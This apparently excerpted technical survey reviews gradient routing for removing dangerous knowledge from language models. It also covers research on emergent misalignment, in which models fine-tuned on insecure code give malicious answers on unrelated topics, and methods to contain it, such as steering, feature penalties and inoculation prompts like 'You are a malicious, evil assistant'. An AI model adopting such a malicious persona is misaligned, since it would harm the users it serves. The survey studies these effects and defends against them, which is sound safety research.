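A language model trained on virology papers could help someone make a vaccine or a weapon, so a developer might want to remove that knowledge from the version that most people use. After training, the developer can try "unlearning" methods, which fine-tune the model to do badly on a topic. These mostly hide the knowledge, and a little more fine-tuning brings it back. One reason may be that ordinary training entangles memorised text with general language ability, as Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) found in *Memorization Sinks*. Data filtering, which leaves the material out of training, is more reliable, but someone has to find nearly all of the material, and each version of the model needs its own training run.

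*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposes training the model on all the data but letting the material in question update only a chosen part of the network. Deleting that part afterwards should remove what the model learned from that material.

### The masked update

Divide the weights into two blocks, F for knowledge to forget and R for knowledge to retain. Each example comes with two numbers, m_F and m_R, that determine which blocks may learn from it:

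F_new = F − η · m_F · g_F

R_new = R − η · m_R · g_R

Here η is the step size, and g_F and g_R are the gradients for the two blocks. An example labelled as virology has m_F = 1 and m_R = 0. An unlabelled example has m_F = m_R = 1, so it updates both blocks as in ordinary training. In the basic method, both blocks contribute to every prediction, and the masks restrict only the learning.

Suppose each block has one weight, f in one and r in the other. The model's answer to a virology question is f + r, and the right answer is 1. With the loss ½(f + r − 1)², both weights have the same gradient, f + r − 1. Both start at zero, and the learning rate η is 0.1. A labelled example raises f to 0.1 and leaves r unchanged. The error is now 0.9, so an unlabelled example raises both weights by 0.09. If labelled and unlabelled examples keep alternating, f ends at about 0.68 and r at about 0.32. Deleting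 f then reduces the answer from 1 to 0.32.

If the developer had filtered out the labelled half instead, the model would still have learned the full answer from the unlabelled half. Routing does better here because training on the labelled examples leaves less for the model to learn from the unlabelled ones. But this depends on the order of the examples. If all the unlabelled examples came first, f and r would each reach 0.5, and the model would have nothing left to learn from the labelled ones.

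### The first experiments

Cloud and colleagues began with a network that compresses an image of a digit into 32 numbers and then redraws it. They confined what it learned from the digits 0 to 4 to one half of these numbers, and what it learned from 5 to 9 to the other half. A second network, given only the half for 5 to 9, could redraw those digits but drew almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

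They then trained a language model with 28 million weights on children's stories, and tried to remove what it learned from stories that mention forests, trees or woodlands. When all of these stories were labelled, the effect of filtering best survived retraining on 64 of them. When some labels were missing, routing removed more than filtering did, both before and after retraining. But routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed.

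A larger test, on a model with 700 million weights, was less convincing. The researchers labelled only 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "PCR", and routed them to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons damaged the model generally, raising the loss by 1.69 on biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The researchers repaired the model with a little training on web text, then retrained it on two biology texts. Its loss was still 0.18 above the original value on biology and 0.03 above it on web text. Some of the removal was therefore specific to biology, but the test didn't include a model trained on filtered data for comparison.

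Routing can also separate behaviours. In another experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a diamond on a small grid and avoid a ghost, but the reward differed between the two only on some squares, and the agent could see which ones. With ordinary training, the agent learned to avoid the ghost only on those squares. Cloud and colleagues routed the cases from those squares into a diamond module and a ghost module, then used only the diamond module. When the reward differed on 5% of squares, this worked about as well as the other methods did with six times as many.

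### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Cloud and colleagues masked gradients as they passed through a layer's outputs. This also changes the gradients that reach earlier layers, and it still lets forbidden examples update some weights outside the chosen block. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, instead masked the gradients of the weights themselves, a method they call selective gradient masking. It treats examples in three ways:

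| Label | Block F during prediction | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Forget | Active | F only |
| Retain | Set to zero | R only |
| None | Active | Both |

Setting F to zero on some harmless examples prepares the model to work without it.

In their most realistic test, they trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. Block F had one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer. An automatic classifier gave each article one topic, so biology in a medicine article, for example, had no label. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles (narrow filter) and another that also left out medicine, chemistry and environmental articles (broad filter).

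The table gives the drop in ability as a share of training computation. A value of 38% means ordinary training on all the data could have reached the same loss with 38% less computation. Higher values are better for biology.

| Method | Biology | Neighbouring topics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Broad filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

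The filtered models have negative values for general knowledge because they spent the saved computation on other articles. (Shilov and colleagues give the general cost of masking as 5% in one place and 6% in another.)

Masking removed the most biology knowledge, and at any given loss on other topics, the masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model. But the narrow filter removed almost as much and did far less damage to medicine and chemistry, so a developer who cares about those subjects might prefer it.

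The researchers then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it was as good at biology as an ordinary model. This took 50 steps after a standard unlearning method called RMU, 325 after the narrow filter, and 350 after either the broad filter or masking. A generally weaker model might also relearn more slowly, so they repeated the test with filtered models stopped early, at the same general loss as the masked one. The masked model then took about as long to relearn biology as the narrowly filtered one, but its biology loss fell faster at first. Some of the knowledge was therefore easy to recover, although the removal overall was about as durable as filtering.

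Routing is attractive because a single training run could give trusted users the full model and everyone else the reduced one. But this model was already poor at biology before the deletion, with a shortfall of 85%, presumably because so few weights could learn from the biology articles. A version with looser masks and a larger block F had a shortfall of only 30% before deletion, and deletion still raised it to 88%.

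### Larger models and several topics

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave each sensitive topic its own small module of extra neurons in every layer. Text on a topic always updated that topic's module, but only sometimes updated the shared weights. They trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights on web text, code and scientific papers, with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp as the separate topics.

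Ability is measured here as the fraction of ordinary training after which a standard model reached the same loss, so a score of 1 means full ability. With complete labels, the method came close to filtering at every model size, but needed one training run where filtering needed five. In a small model trained on stories, ability on deleted topics was 0.77 and rose to 0.86 after fine-tuning on them, compared with 0.78 and 0.87 for filtering. With an unlearning method, ability rose from 0.84 to 0.98, so fine-tuning reversed almost all of the method's effect.

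Designers can adjust how well the knowledge is separated by changing how often topic text may update the shared weights. With the same story data and architecture, going from never to always allowing these updates raised ability on the other stories from 0.90 to 0.97, and on the deleted topics from 0.69 to 0.89. After fine-tuning, ability on the deleted topics reached 0.78 when the updates were never allowed and 0.97 when they always were. This is good evidence that the masked update produces the separation, since adding modules without it achieved little.

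With complete labels, however, a simpler method did about as well. It trains a model on filtered data, then freezes it and adds a LoRA correction for each topic. Gradient routing was better at combining topics. The model's virology ability stayed the same when all four modules were active, while adding several LoRA corrections together made the model worse on every topic.

As models got larger, filtered models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed topics, and routed models followed the same trend. But Roland and colleagues point out that larger models were still better at these topics in absolute terms. The tests with 2 and 5 billion weights had only one run each.

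Cloud co-wrote all three of these papers, so work by other groups is especially useful. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) used masked updates to plant personal details of invented people in known places in two open models, one with 1 billion weights and one with 7 billion. The invented people were divided into groups, and training on each group's details could update only that group's own random 5% of the eligible weights. The models' scores on general benchmarks changed little.

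The researchers then tried to remove the details. Three existing unlearning methods were hardly better than chance at changing the right weights. A simple method given the correct locations left the fewest email addresses recoverable after further fine-tuning, but one of the existing methods was just as robust for numerical details such as phone numbers. The study suggests that knowing where a model stores something makes removal more durable, though it didn't compare masking with filtering.

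### When labels are missing or wrong

Any forbidden text that the filter misses trains the model in the usual way. Shilov and colleagues measured this weakness with a model of 64 million weights trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the knowledge to remove. They hid the labels of some Spanish stories, then asked how much Spanish text an ordinary model would need to be trained on to do equally well.

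With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the masked model read 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. For filtering, this share is 100% by definition. With masking, it stayed at 2% or less when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. The share was lower in larger models, though the largest was still tiny.

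They also tried a full range of classifier errors, including English stories wrongly labelled as Spanish. Masking removed more Spanish than filtering did unless the classifier found every Spanish story, but the masked model was usually worse at English.

In a test on a model with 400 million weights, Roland and colleagues removed half of all labels. After they deleted the modules, ability on the sensitive topics was 0.60 with routing and 0.85 with filtering or LoRA. General ability was 0.96 with routing and 0.99 with filtering. This is the clearest case in which changing the learning algorithm worked better than changing the data. Still, 0.60 is far from zero, partly because general reading ability helps a model predict text on any topic.

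### Why unlabelled examples reach the chosen weights

Cloud and colleagues call their explanation "absorption", and the two-weight example illustrates it. Labelled examples first build useful features in the chosen weights. These features then help predict similar unlabelled text, which reduces the error, so training pushes the rest of the network less strongly to learn the same thing.

One piece of evidence comes from a model in which only the token "California" was routed to a single channel of the residual stream. The channel also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which had no labels. Another comes from DEMix, an older design in which only one module per layer takes part in each prediction. The module for forbidden stories therefore can't reduce the error on unlabelled ones, and DEMix did not show absorption.

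Shilov and colleagues switched off the masks in a masked model and used gradients to measure how strongly new examples would update each block relative to its size. Spanish examples mostly updated the Spanish block, as absorption predicts. But the other block received updates of similar size from both languages, only slightly stronger from English. The researchers suggest that the direction of the updates also matters, but they didn't measure it. Roland and colleagues also attribute their result to absorption without testing it directly, so there is better evidence for the benefit than for absorption as its cause.

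### Limits

Gradient routing can work when some labels are missing, but it still needs many correct ones. In the tests with hidden labels, the researchers hid them at random, so the labelled and unlabelled texts were alike. A real classifier is more likely to miss unusual cases, such as a virology method described in a chemistry paper, and these might not activate the features the model learned from labelled examples. Roland and colleagues list such non-random errors as an open question, along with how to train a routed model to follow instructions. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not applied the method to its production models.

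Some knowledge may also be impossible to separate. Much of what someone needs to know to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology, and the damage to medicine and chemistry in the Wikipedia test shows how extensive such overlap can be. Routing might remove knowledge more precisely than filtering, but Roland and colleagues accept that there may be no way to separate abilities that overlap heavily. Like Shilov and colleagues, they also measured prediction loss rather than whether a model could help with a dangerous task.

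Finally, a user can supply the missing knowledge by pasting a virology paper into the prompt, because deleting the chosen weights doesn't stop the model from reading and reasoning about what it is given. Filtered models have this weakness, and Shilov and colleagues expect masked models to share it, so they recommend masking only alongside other safeguards.

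## Limiting how far bad behaviour spreads in fine-tuning

Gradient routing limits where a network stores what it learns, but developers would also like to limit the situations in which a model applies it. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), this misalignment did not appear when they fine-tuned the model on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational.

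The training examples contain only coding requests, so a model that writes insecure code but otherwise behaves well would fit them as well as a model that is malicious about everything. Which of the two training produces therefore depends on inductive bias. A learning algorithm that favoured the first kind of model would directly apply Pascanu and colleagues' proposal.

### How researchers measure it

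The usual test is to ask a model eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, many times each. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

On these eight questions, about 20% of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers were misaligned. But Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues chose the questions because they gave interesting results, and that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein wrote 240 new prompts and fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code. Only two, each with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both training runs.

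*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the rate also depends on which model does the scoring and where the thresholds lie, and that it can fail to distinguish malice from a general loss of ability. Superficial features of the training data matter too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), misaligned models seemed to recover after seeing only a few good examples, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length.

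### Why the broad solution is easier to learn

Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared the two solutions and found that the broad one needed a smaller change to the weights and was more stable. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) summarises their work.

A toy model shows how bad behaviour can spread in fine-tuning. Let b be the size of a change that makes the model more malicious everywhere, and n the size of a change that affects only its code. Suppose that fitting the data requires 2b + n = 1. The factor of 2 represents the assumption that the original model already has a malicious persona, learned from human text, which is easy to strengthen. Gradient descent starting from b = n = 0 stops at the nearest perfect fit, b = 0.4 and n = 0.2, so the model becomes more malicious everywhere. The purely narrow fit, b =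 0 and n = 1, is more than twice as far from the starting point.

Soligo and colleagues suppressed the broad behaviour by adding a penalty to the loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × KL divergence from the original model

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. A little more training without the penalty made the misbehaviour spread again. In the toy model, further training would not change a narrow solution that fit the data perfectly. But real fine-tuning rarely fits the data perfectly, and strengthening the persona is presumably still an easy way to reduce the remaining error.

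### Limiting the update with LoRA

Most of these experiments use LoRA, in which the trained correction to each frozen weight matrix W is the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

W_new = W + BA

If W is 1,000 by 1,000, B might be 1,000 by 2 and A might be 2 by 1,000. Training then adjusts 4,000 numbers instead of a million. The shared dimension, here 2, is the rank. Developers can add BA to W after training, so the finished model has the same architecture as before. Any difference from ordinary fine-tuning on the same data therefore comes from the learning algorithm.

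In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (2025), the research organisation FAR AI suggested that LoRA itself encourages the broad solution. A low-rank correction may not have enough capacity to encode a new skill, so it strengthens an existing persona that would write insecure code. In the toy model, a method that can't change n has to fit the data with b alone, which raises b from 0.4 to 0.5. FAR AI predicted that misalignment would peak at intermediate ranks, because a model would learn too little of anything at very low ranks and could learn the skill directly at high ranks.

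The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three random seeds per rank. The model always learned the coding task better at higher ranks. Average misalignment rose with rank up to about 50 and then fell, as predicted.

This is weak support, as FAR AI acknowledges. Only about 2% of answers were misaligned, and two questions accounted for most of the pattern. Some misalignment remained at high ranks. The researchers also had to store the model at four-bit precision for ranks above 192, so those runs differed from the others in precision as well as rank.

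Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found a larger effect in the general-purpose version of the same model. The share of misaligned answers fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64, with no peak in between. Over four seeds, 3.4% of answers were misaligned after rank-32 LoRA, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight. However, one of the LoRA runs showed almost no misalignment.

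The higher ranks also reached a lower training loss, so Drake and Eberstadt don't attribute the trend to rank alone. The amount of learning is less likely to explain the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning, because misalignment stayed close to zero even in a full fine-tuning run that reached about the same training loss as LoRA.

However, this advantage depended on both the model and the data. The 7- and 14-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5 had little misalignment at any rank. When the 32-billion-weight model was trained on bad medical advice instead of insecure code, about 22% of its answers were misaligned after full fine-tuning and 25% after LoRA. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that bad medical advice is already close to general malice in the model's representations, so learning it causes broad misbehaviour even when the method has the capacity for a narrow solution.

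### Removing or adding a concept during training

A more direct approach is to find the persona in the model's activations and stop training from using it. Concept ablation fine-tuning, introduced by Casademunt and colleagues in 2025, has three steps:

1. Find directions in the activations that correspond to unwanted concepts.
2. Remove the part of each activation that lies along these directions throughout fine-tuning.
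3. Stop removing it when training ends.

In the toy model, b then has no effect on the loss, so training leaves it at zero and has to raise n to 1. According to Drake and Eberstadt, the method reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold in a model with 24 billion weights. The main drawback is the work needed to find the directions. Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a very large set. A person then has to interpret those features for every new model.

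Preventative steering, proposed by Runjin Chen and colleagues, makes the model more malicious during fine-tuning to limit how far bad behaviour spreads. The researchers have the model answer questions when instructed to be evil and again when instructed to be helpful. They subtract the average activations for the helpful answers from those for the evil answers to get a persona vector. They add a multiple of this vector to the model's activations throughout fine-tuning and stop when training ends.

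Suppose the steering contributes s to the malicious change, so fitting the data now requires 2(b + s) + n = 1. If s is 0.5, the model already fits the data, and training changes nothing. When the steering is removed after training, the model is no more malicious than before, but it also hasn't learned to write insecure code.

Steering in the opposite direction should backfire. If s is −0.5, gradient descent compensates by raising b to 0.8, twice its value without steering. Drake and Eberstadt saw this when they fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. Steering away from the malicious direction during training raised misalignment from 24% to 50% in a 7-billion-weight model and from 19% to 28% in a 32-billion-weight one. Steering along a random direction didn't raise it. So subtracting a concept can have the opposite effect to removing it.

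### Penalising chosen features

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) penalised specific features instead. They looked for sparse-autoencoder features that changed between a normal model and a deliberately misaligned one. They kept 20 that made the normal model misbehave when pushed one way and made the misaligned model behave better when pushed the other way.

For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

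λ × max(0, new activation − original activation)²

If the feature's activation was 2 in the original model, a value of 2.5 adds a penalty of 0.25λ, while any value below 2 adds none. For features that fall with misalignment, decreases are penalised instead. Training also requires running a frozen copy of the original model on every example to get the original activations.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with six kinds of bad data, such as incorrect legal advice. They had chosen the features using only bad financial advice, yet the penalty reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93%. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the model gave the bad advice it was trained to give about 4% less often. In their tests, KL penalties, preventative steering and changing the training prompt all gave worse trade-offs.

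These results come from a single pass through the data. With more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under a strong penalty. A new search found other features in the same layer that could also cause misbehaviour, and penalising both sets kept misalignment lower. The model seems to have become misaligned through features other than the original 20, so blocking a few features can delay broad misalignment without preventing it.

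### Changing the prompt or the data

Inoculation prompting adds a line to the training prompts without changing the learning algorithm. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. When every training prompt included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English once they removed the instruction.

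For emergent misalignment, the instruction was "You are a malicious, evil assistant". GPT-4.1 still learned to write insecure code, but almost all of the broad misbehaviour disappeared. The instruction plays a similar role to steering. It makes the bad answers less surprising, so there is less pressure during training to change the model's general character. The instruction has to describe the bad behaviour, and a similar prompt that didn't mention it had no benefit.

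Inoculation takes almost no extra work and doesn't require access to the model's activations. Developers of frontier models already use it, according to *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026). But the misbehaviour can return when a later prompt resembles the one used in training. Inoculation may therefore tie the bad behaviour to certain prompts, somewhat as gradient routing ties knowledge to certain weights.

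Another option is to mix good examples into the fine-tuning data. Kaczér and colleagues compared this with several other methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuning it on insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice. They tried harmless conversations picked at random, and also ones picked because deliberately misaligned models predicted them much worse than the original model did. In both cases, they added 5% to the training data.

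The next table averages their results over the four datasets. "Narrow" is the share of misaligned answers on the topic of the training data, so a high value means the model learned what it was taught. The last column is accuracy after separate training on arithmetic in which symbols such as + and − swap meanings. This tests whether a method blocks harmless learning.

| Method | Broad misalignment | Narrow misalignment | Incoherent answers | Swapped arithmetic |
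|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% | 34.0% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% | 35.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% | 35.6% |
| Random good examples | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% | 33.9% |
| Selected good examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% | 35.7% |

Selected examples were the best compromise. They removed nearly as much broad misalignment as steering did, and the model still learned the narrow behaviour. The KL penalty stopped the model from learning the swapped arithmetic, but it did not interfere with learning to answer questions in Faroese. Consistent with the toy model, steering reduced narrow learning for three of the four datasets, but not for insecure code.

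Steering also failed badly in reinforcement learning. A smaller model's accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 66% to 91% with ordinary training but fell to 38% with strong steering, while inoculation did no harm.

Each result in the table comes from a single run. Inoculation worked better on a larger model. Kaczér and colleagues didn't test concept ablation or the BLOCK-EM penalty, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu didn't test selected examples, so these two studies don't show whether the best change to the algorithm beats the best change to the data.

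Changing the pretraining data may not stop bad behaviour from spreading in fine-tuning. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), changing this data made models better behaved before fine-tuning, but all the models still became misaligned after fine-tuning on harmful advice.

### Changing only the learning rate

All of these interventions require knowing which behaviour to prevent. It would be more convenient if an ordinary training setting, such as the learning-rate schedule, could lead to the narrow solution. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), an ICML workshop paper, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for such a schedule and didn't find one.

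One experiment compared pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and better behaviour on unrelated questions than the other. A large difference in behaviour would suggest that the training schedule had led to a different kind of solution. With 24 test questions, the largest difference was about 16 points on a 100-point scale. With 200 or more questions, it shrank to between 1.5 and about 4 points, so the larger gap was probably mostly noise. Runs that fitted the harmful data better were generally more misaligned, whichever schedule they used.

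*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested 29 learning-rate schedules from only two families, one in which the rate falls along a cosine curve, sometimes with restarts, and one in which it repeatedly rises and falls. It used only one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, one dataset of risky financial advice, and one fine-tuning method, LoRA. A schedule changes the size of each step, whereas a different preconditioner also changes how the step divides the correction among the weights. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their schedules may not have reached meaningfully different minima. The result is evidence against an easy fix through these schedules, but it provides little evidence about other ways to change a learning algorithm.

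A lower learning rate or early stopping can still help if the developer accepts a slightly worse fit. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models often learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, stopping early left no statistically significant misalignment and kept at least 90% of the coding skill. For GPT-4o, a learning rate of 3% of the default removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the skill. Zhang and colleagues, who required an equal or lower training loss, would not have counted these results as successes.

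When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned on bad medical advice, stopping early enough to avoid misalignment meant losing more than 10% of what the model had learned. Financial advice may behave more like medical advice than like code, which would make the problem especially hard to fix with a schedule.

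## How the algorithm compares with architecture and data

A developer can often get the same property by changing the architecture or the data instead of the learning algorithm. The table compares these options for the eight cases so far.

| Target property | Change to the learning algorithm | Could architecture or data do the same? | Main cost of changing the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights that tolerate pruning | Updates that favour large weights | Architecture: yes, by reparametrising the weights | Slower training, more settings to tune |
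| Readable circuits | A hard limit on nonzero weights | Architecture: partly, by letting few neurons be active at once | 100 to 1,000 times the computation |
| Simple or rich features | SGD, Adam or Muon | Architecture: yes, through the activation function. Data: yes, and balanced examples had a much larger effect | The bias may not suit the task |
| Tolerance of changed weights | SAM or a high learning rate | Architecture: possibly, through normalisation and embeddings | Up to twice the computation for SAM, about 10% more if used only at the end |
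| Robustness to changed inputs | Adversarial training or group DRO | Data: partly, by sampling rare groups more often | Lower average accuracy, and either extra gradients or group labels |
| Less forgetting | Shampoo, the pretraining optimiser or RL | Data: yes, by replaying old examples | Extra memory for Shampoo, a way to score answers for RL |
| Removable knowledge | Masked updates | Data: yes, by filtering, if the labels are nearly complete | Some loss of general ability and of neighbouring topics |
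| Bad behaviour that stays narrow | Penalties or steering | Data: yes, by adding selected good examples | Weaker learning of some new tasks |

Changing the training data is a strong alternative to changing the learning algorithm when the property concerns the model's outputs, because a developer can often find examples of the desired outputs. Examples can't specify sparse weights or tolerance of rounding, so the main alternative for those properties is to change the model itself.

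### When a change to the model is a change to the optimiser

Powerpropagation can be written as a reparametrisation or, for small steps, as a preconditioner. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows when one form can be translated into the other.

They write the weights w as a function of other variables x and train x by gradient descent. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of w with respect to x. By the chain rule, w then moves in the direction

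−J Jᵀ g

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to w. Mirror descent also multiplies g by a matrix, the inverse of the second derivatives of some convex function R. The two methods are the same if the matrices are equal. For a single weight w = x², J is 2x, so J Jᵀ is 4x², or 4w. The weight moves in proportion to its own size, as in the multiplicative rule.

Li and colleagues prove that gradient descent on x is mirror descent on w under three main conditions:

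- The steps are infinitely small.
- The parametrisation is regular, meaning that small changes in x can move w in every direction. The function w = x² fails this at x = 0, where the weight gets stuck.
- The parametrisation is commuting, meaning that if one follows the gradients of two weights in turn, the order doesn't matter.

The function R then depends on the parametrisation and the starting point but not on the loss. If a linear model reaches a perfect fit, that fit is the one with the smallest R, so a designer can know the bias before seeing any data.

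The commuting condition is necessary in many cases because mirror descent's position depends only on the sum of the gradients so far, not on their order. The condition holds if each weight has its own variables, as in w₁ = x₁² and w₂ = x₂². It can fail when weights share variables, as it does in matrix factorisation.

For example, suppose a matrix has the entries u₁², u₁u₂ and u₂², and both variables start at 1. Following the gradient of u₁² for a certain time doubles u₁, and following the gradient of u₁u₂ from the starting point for a certain time doubles both variables. Following the first gradient and then the second, for the same times, takes (u₁, u₂) to (3.25, 2.75), while the opposite order gives (4, 2). Mirror descent can't reproduce this dependence on order. Ordinary deep networks also multiply their layers' weight matrices together, so the theorem doesn't show that training them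 is equivalent to mirror descent.

Li and colleagues also prove a converse, that for any mirror descent with a smooth R and infinitely small steps, some reparametrisation makes gradient descent follow the same path. The proof uses Nash's embedding theorem, which guarantees that a curved space fits into a flat space of high enough dimension without changing any lengths. The proof doesn't give a practical way to construct the reparametrisation, which may need more variables than there are weights.

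### Is the algorithm a separate lever?

Pascanu and colleagues give two reasons to design the optimiser as well as the model. Some biases may be easier or more efficient to express in the optimiser, and people who fine-tune a large pretrained model can still choose how to train it, even though its architecture is fixed. These reasons are a reply to the objection that researchers could fix the optimiser and search only over models, because a reparametrisation can achieve anything an optimiser can, and do it equally well. Pascanu and colleagues don't dispute that claim about reparametrisation.

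They concede more than the theorem supports, since the theorem covers only mirror descent. With small gradient steps, doubling the gradient doubles the movement of the weights under any reparametrisation. Sign descent moves the weights the same distance when the gradient doubles, so no reparametrisation trained by gradient descent can reproduce it. Adam and Muon also largely remove the gradient's scale. Pascanu and colleagues themselves use "duality" informally and say that establishing a duality would take considerably more work.

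Changing the algorithm can be more convenient than reparametrising the model, even where one translates exactly into the other. Jacobs and Montúfar trained the same kind of network with two mirror maps. The hyperbolic entropy produced a few active neurons, while a map based on the cubes of the weights produced many. Changing a mirror map means changing one formula, whereas a reparametrisation from Nash's theorem might be impossible to write down in practice. But reparametrising can also be the more convenient choice, since Powerpropagation needs only one extra line in the model.

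The argument about pretrained models applies only to changes that would alter what the trained model computes, such as removing half its connections. But a developer can rewrite existing weights in new variables without changing any output. With Powerpropagation at α = 2, for example, a weight of 0.25 becomes φ = 0.5, and fine-tuning can continue from there. LoRA also changes which variables fine-tuning adjusts, and the finished model keeps its original architecture.

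Developers fine-tuning a model that someone else pretrained seem fairly free to choose the optimiser, unless their main aim is to preserve what the model learned in pretraining. Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning with the pretraining optimiser gave the best trade-off between learning and forgetting. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) also reports that matching the optimisers can reduce forgetting of the pretraining text, but that switching between AdamW and Muon did little harm to final performance after general fine-tuning. In models with 1.2 billion weights, a larger share of Muon updates during fine-tuning generally helped, whichever optimiser had been used in pretraining. Muon also remained competitive with AdamW on existing Llama and Qwen models with up to 14 billion weights.

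### Equivariant networks: architecture and optimiser interact

Equivariant networks are a good test of how architecture and the learning algorithm interact because their architecture builds in a symmetry. For example, rotating a molecule also rotates the forces that such a network predicts. These networks can be hard to train, and researchers have mostly responded by loosening the symmetry.

In the ICML workshop paper *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks*, Stupariu and Manolache (2026) kept the architectures fixed and changed the optimiser. They trained three networks to classify three-dimensional objects represented as sets of points. EGNN builds in symmetry under rotations, reflections and shifts, while PointNet and DGCNN mainly build in the fact that the order of the points doesn't matter. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for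 each optimiser. The table gives average accuracy over four runs, on clean and on corrupted objects.

| Network | Adam, clean | Muon, clean | Adam, corrupted | Muon, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGNN | 76.9% | 82.1% | 65.8% | 70.1% |
| PointNet | 84.5% | 87.2% | 72.9% | 75.9% |
| DGCNN | 87.1% | 89.1% | 75.3% | 77.8% |

Architecture still had a larger effect than the optimiser. On clean objects, the best and worst networks differed by 10 points with Adam and 7 with Muon, while switching from Adam to Muon added 2 to 5 points. But Muon helped EGNN the most, so comparing the networks only with Adam would have exaggerated the disadvantage of EGNN's architecture.

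Muon's solutions also generally had weights and internal representations spread over more directions. Their curvature in the steepest direction was 5 to 22 times higher, so the more accurate solutions were sharper by this measure. Stupariu and Manolache don't establish which of these differences, if any, caused the higher accuracy.

The results on molecules were less clear. An equivariant network had a lower average error with Muon on 9 of 12 chemical properties, but many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. A different kind of network did worse with Muon on the ZINC dataset.

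*Equivariance Breaks the Learning Rate* (Manolache and Niepert, 2026) proposes one reason for Muon's advantage. An equivariant layer has separate blocks of weights for different kinds of quantity, such as plain numbers and vectors. Adam scales each weight's step individually but doesn't control the size of a whole block's update. A learning rate low enough for the block with the largest updates may therefore be too low for the others. At Adam's first step, the mismatch in update size between blocks grew with the network's width in an equivariant model but stayed nearly constant in a comparable ordinary model.

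They fixed this by rescaling each of Adam's block updates to a set size. On an artificial task, the widest model had a test loss of 0.230 with Adam, 0.224 with Muon and 0.178 with the rescaled Adam. Tuning Adam's running averages as well lowered the loss to 0.121. On molecular and physical tasks, rescaling generally improved Adam and closed part of the gap to Muon.

At least part of Muon's advantage seems to come from better control over step sizes, which could simply make training more effective. This explanation strengthens the case for designing optimisers and architectures together, but weakens the case that Muon performs better because it leads training to a better kind of solution.

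Whether the optimiser matters much can also depend on the setting. *When and Why Muon Wins* (2026) compares Muon with SGD with momentum. A small image classifier reached about 91.5% accuracy with either. A Llama-style language model with 1.34 billion weights, trained on a billion tokens, reached a loss of 3.22 with Muon and 6.22 with SGD. A loss of 6.22 corresponds to a perplexity of about 500, so the SGD model had learned very little. The gap therefore reflects SGD's failure to train the model rather than a difference between two good solutions.

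### Would almost any optimiser do?

The strongest argument against the importance of the algorithm is that networks can generalise even when trained by methods that don't resemble gradient descent. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) tested several such methods. The simplest, guess and check, draws random weights until the network classifies every training example correctly. With few training examples, these methods did about as well as SGD on new data.

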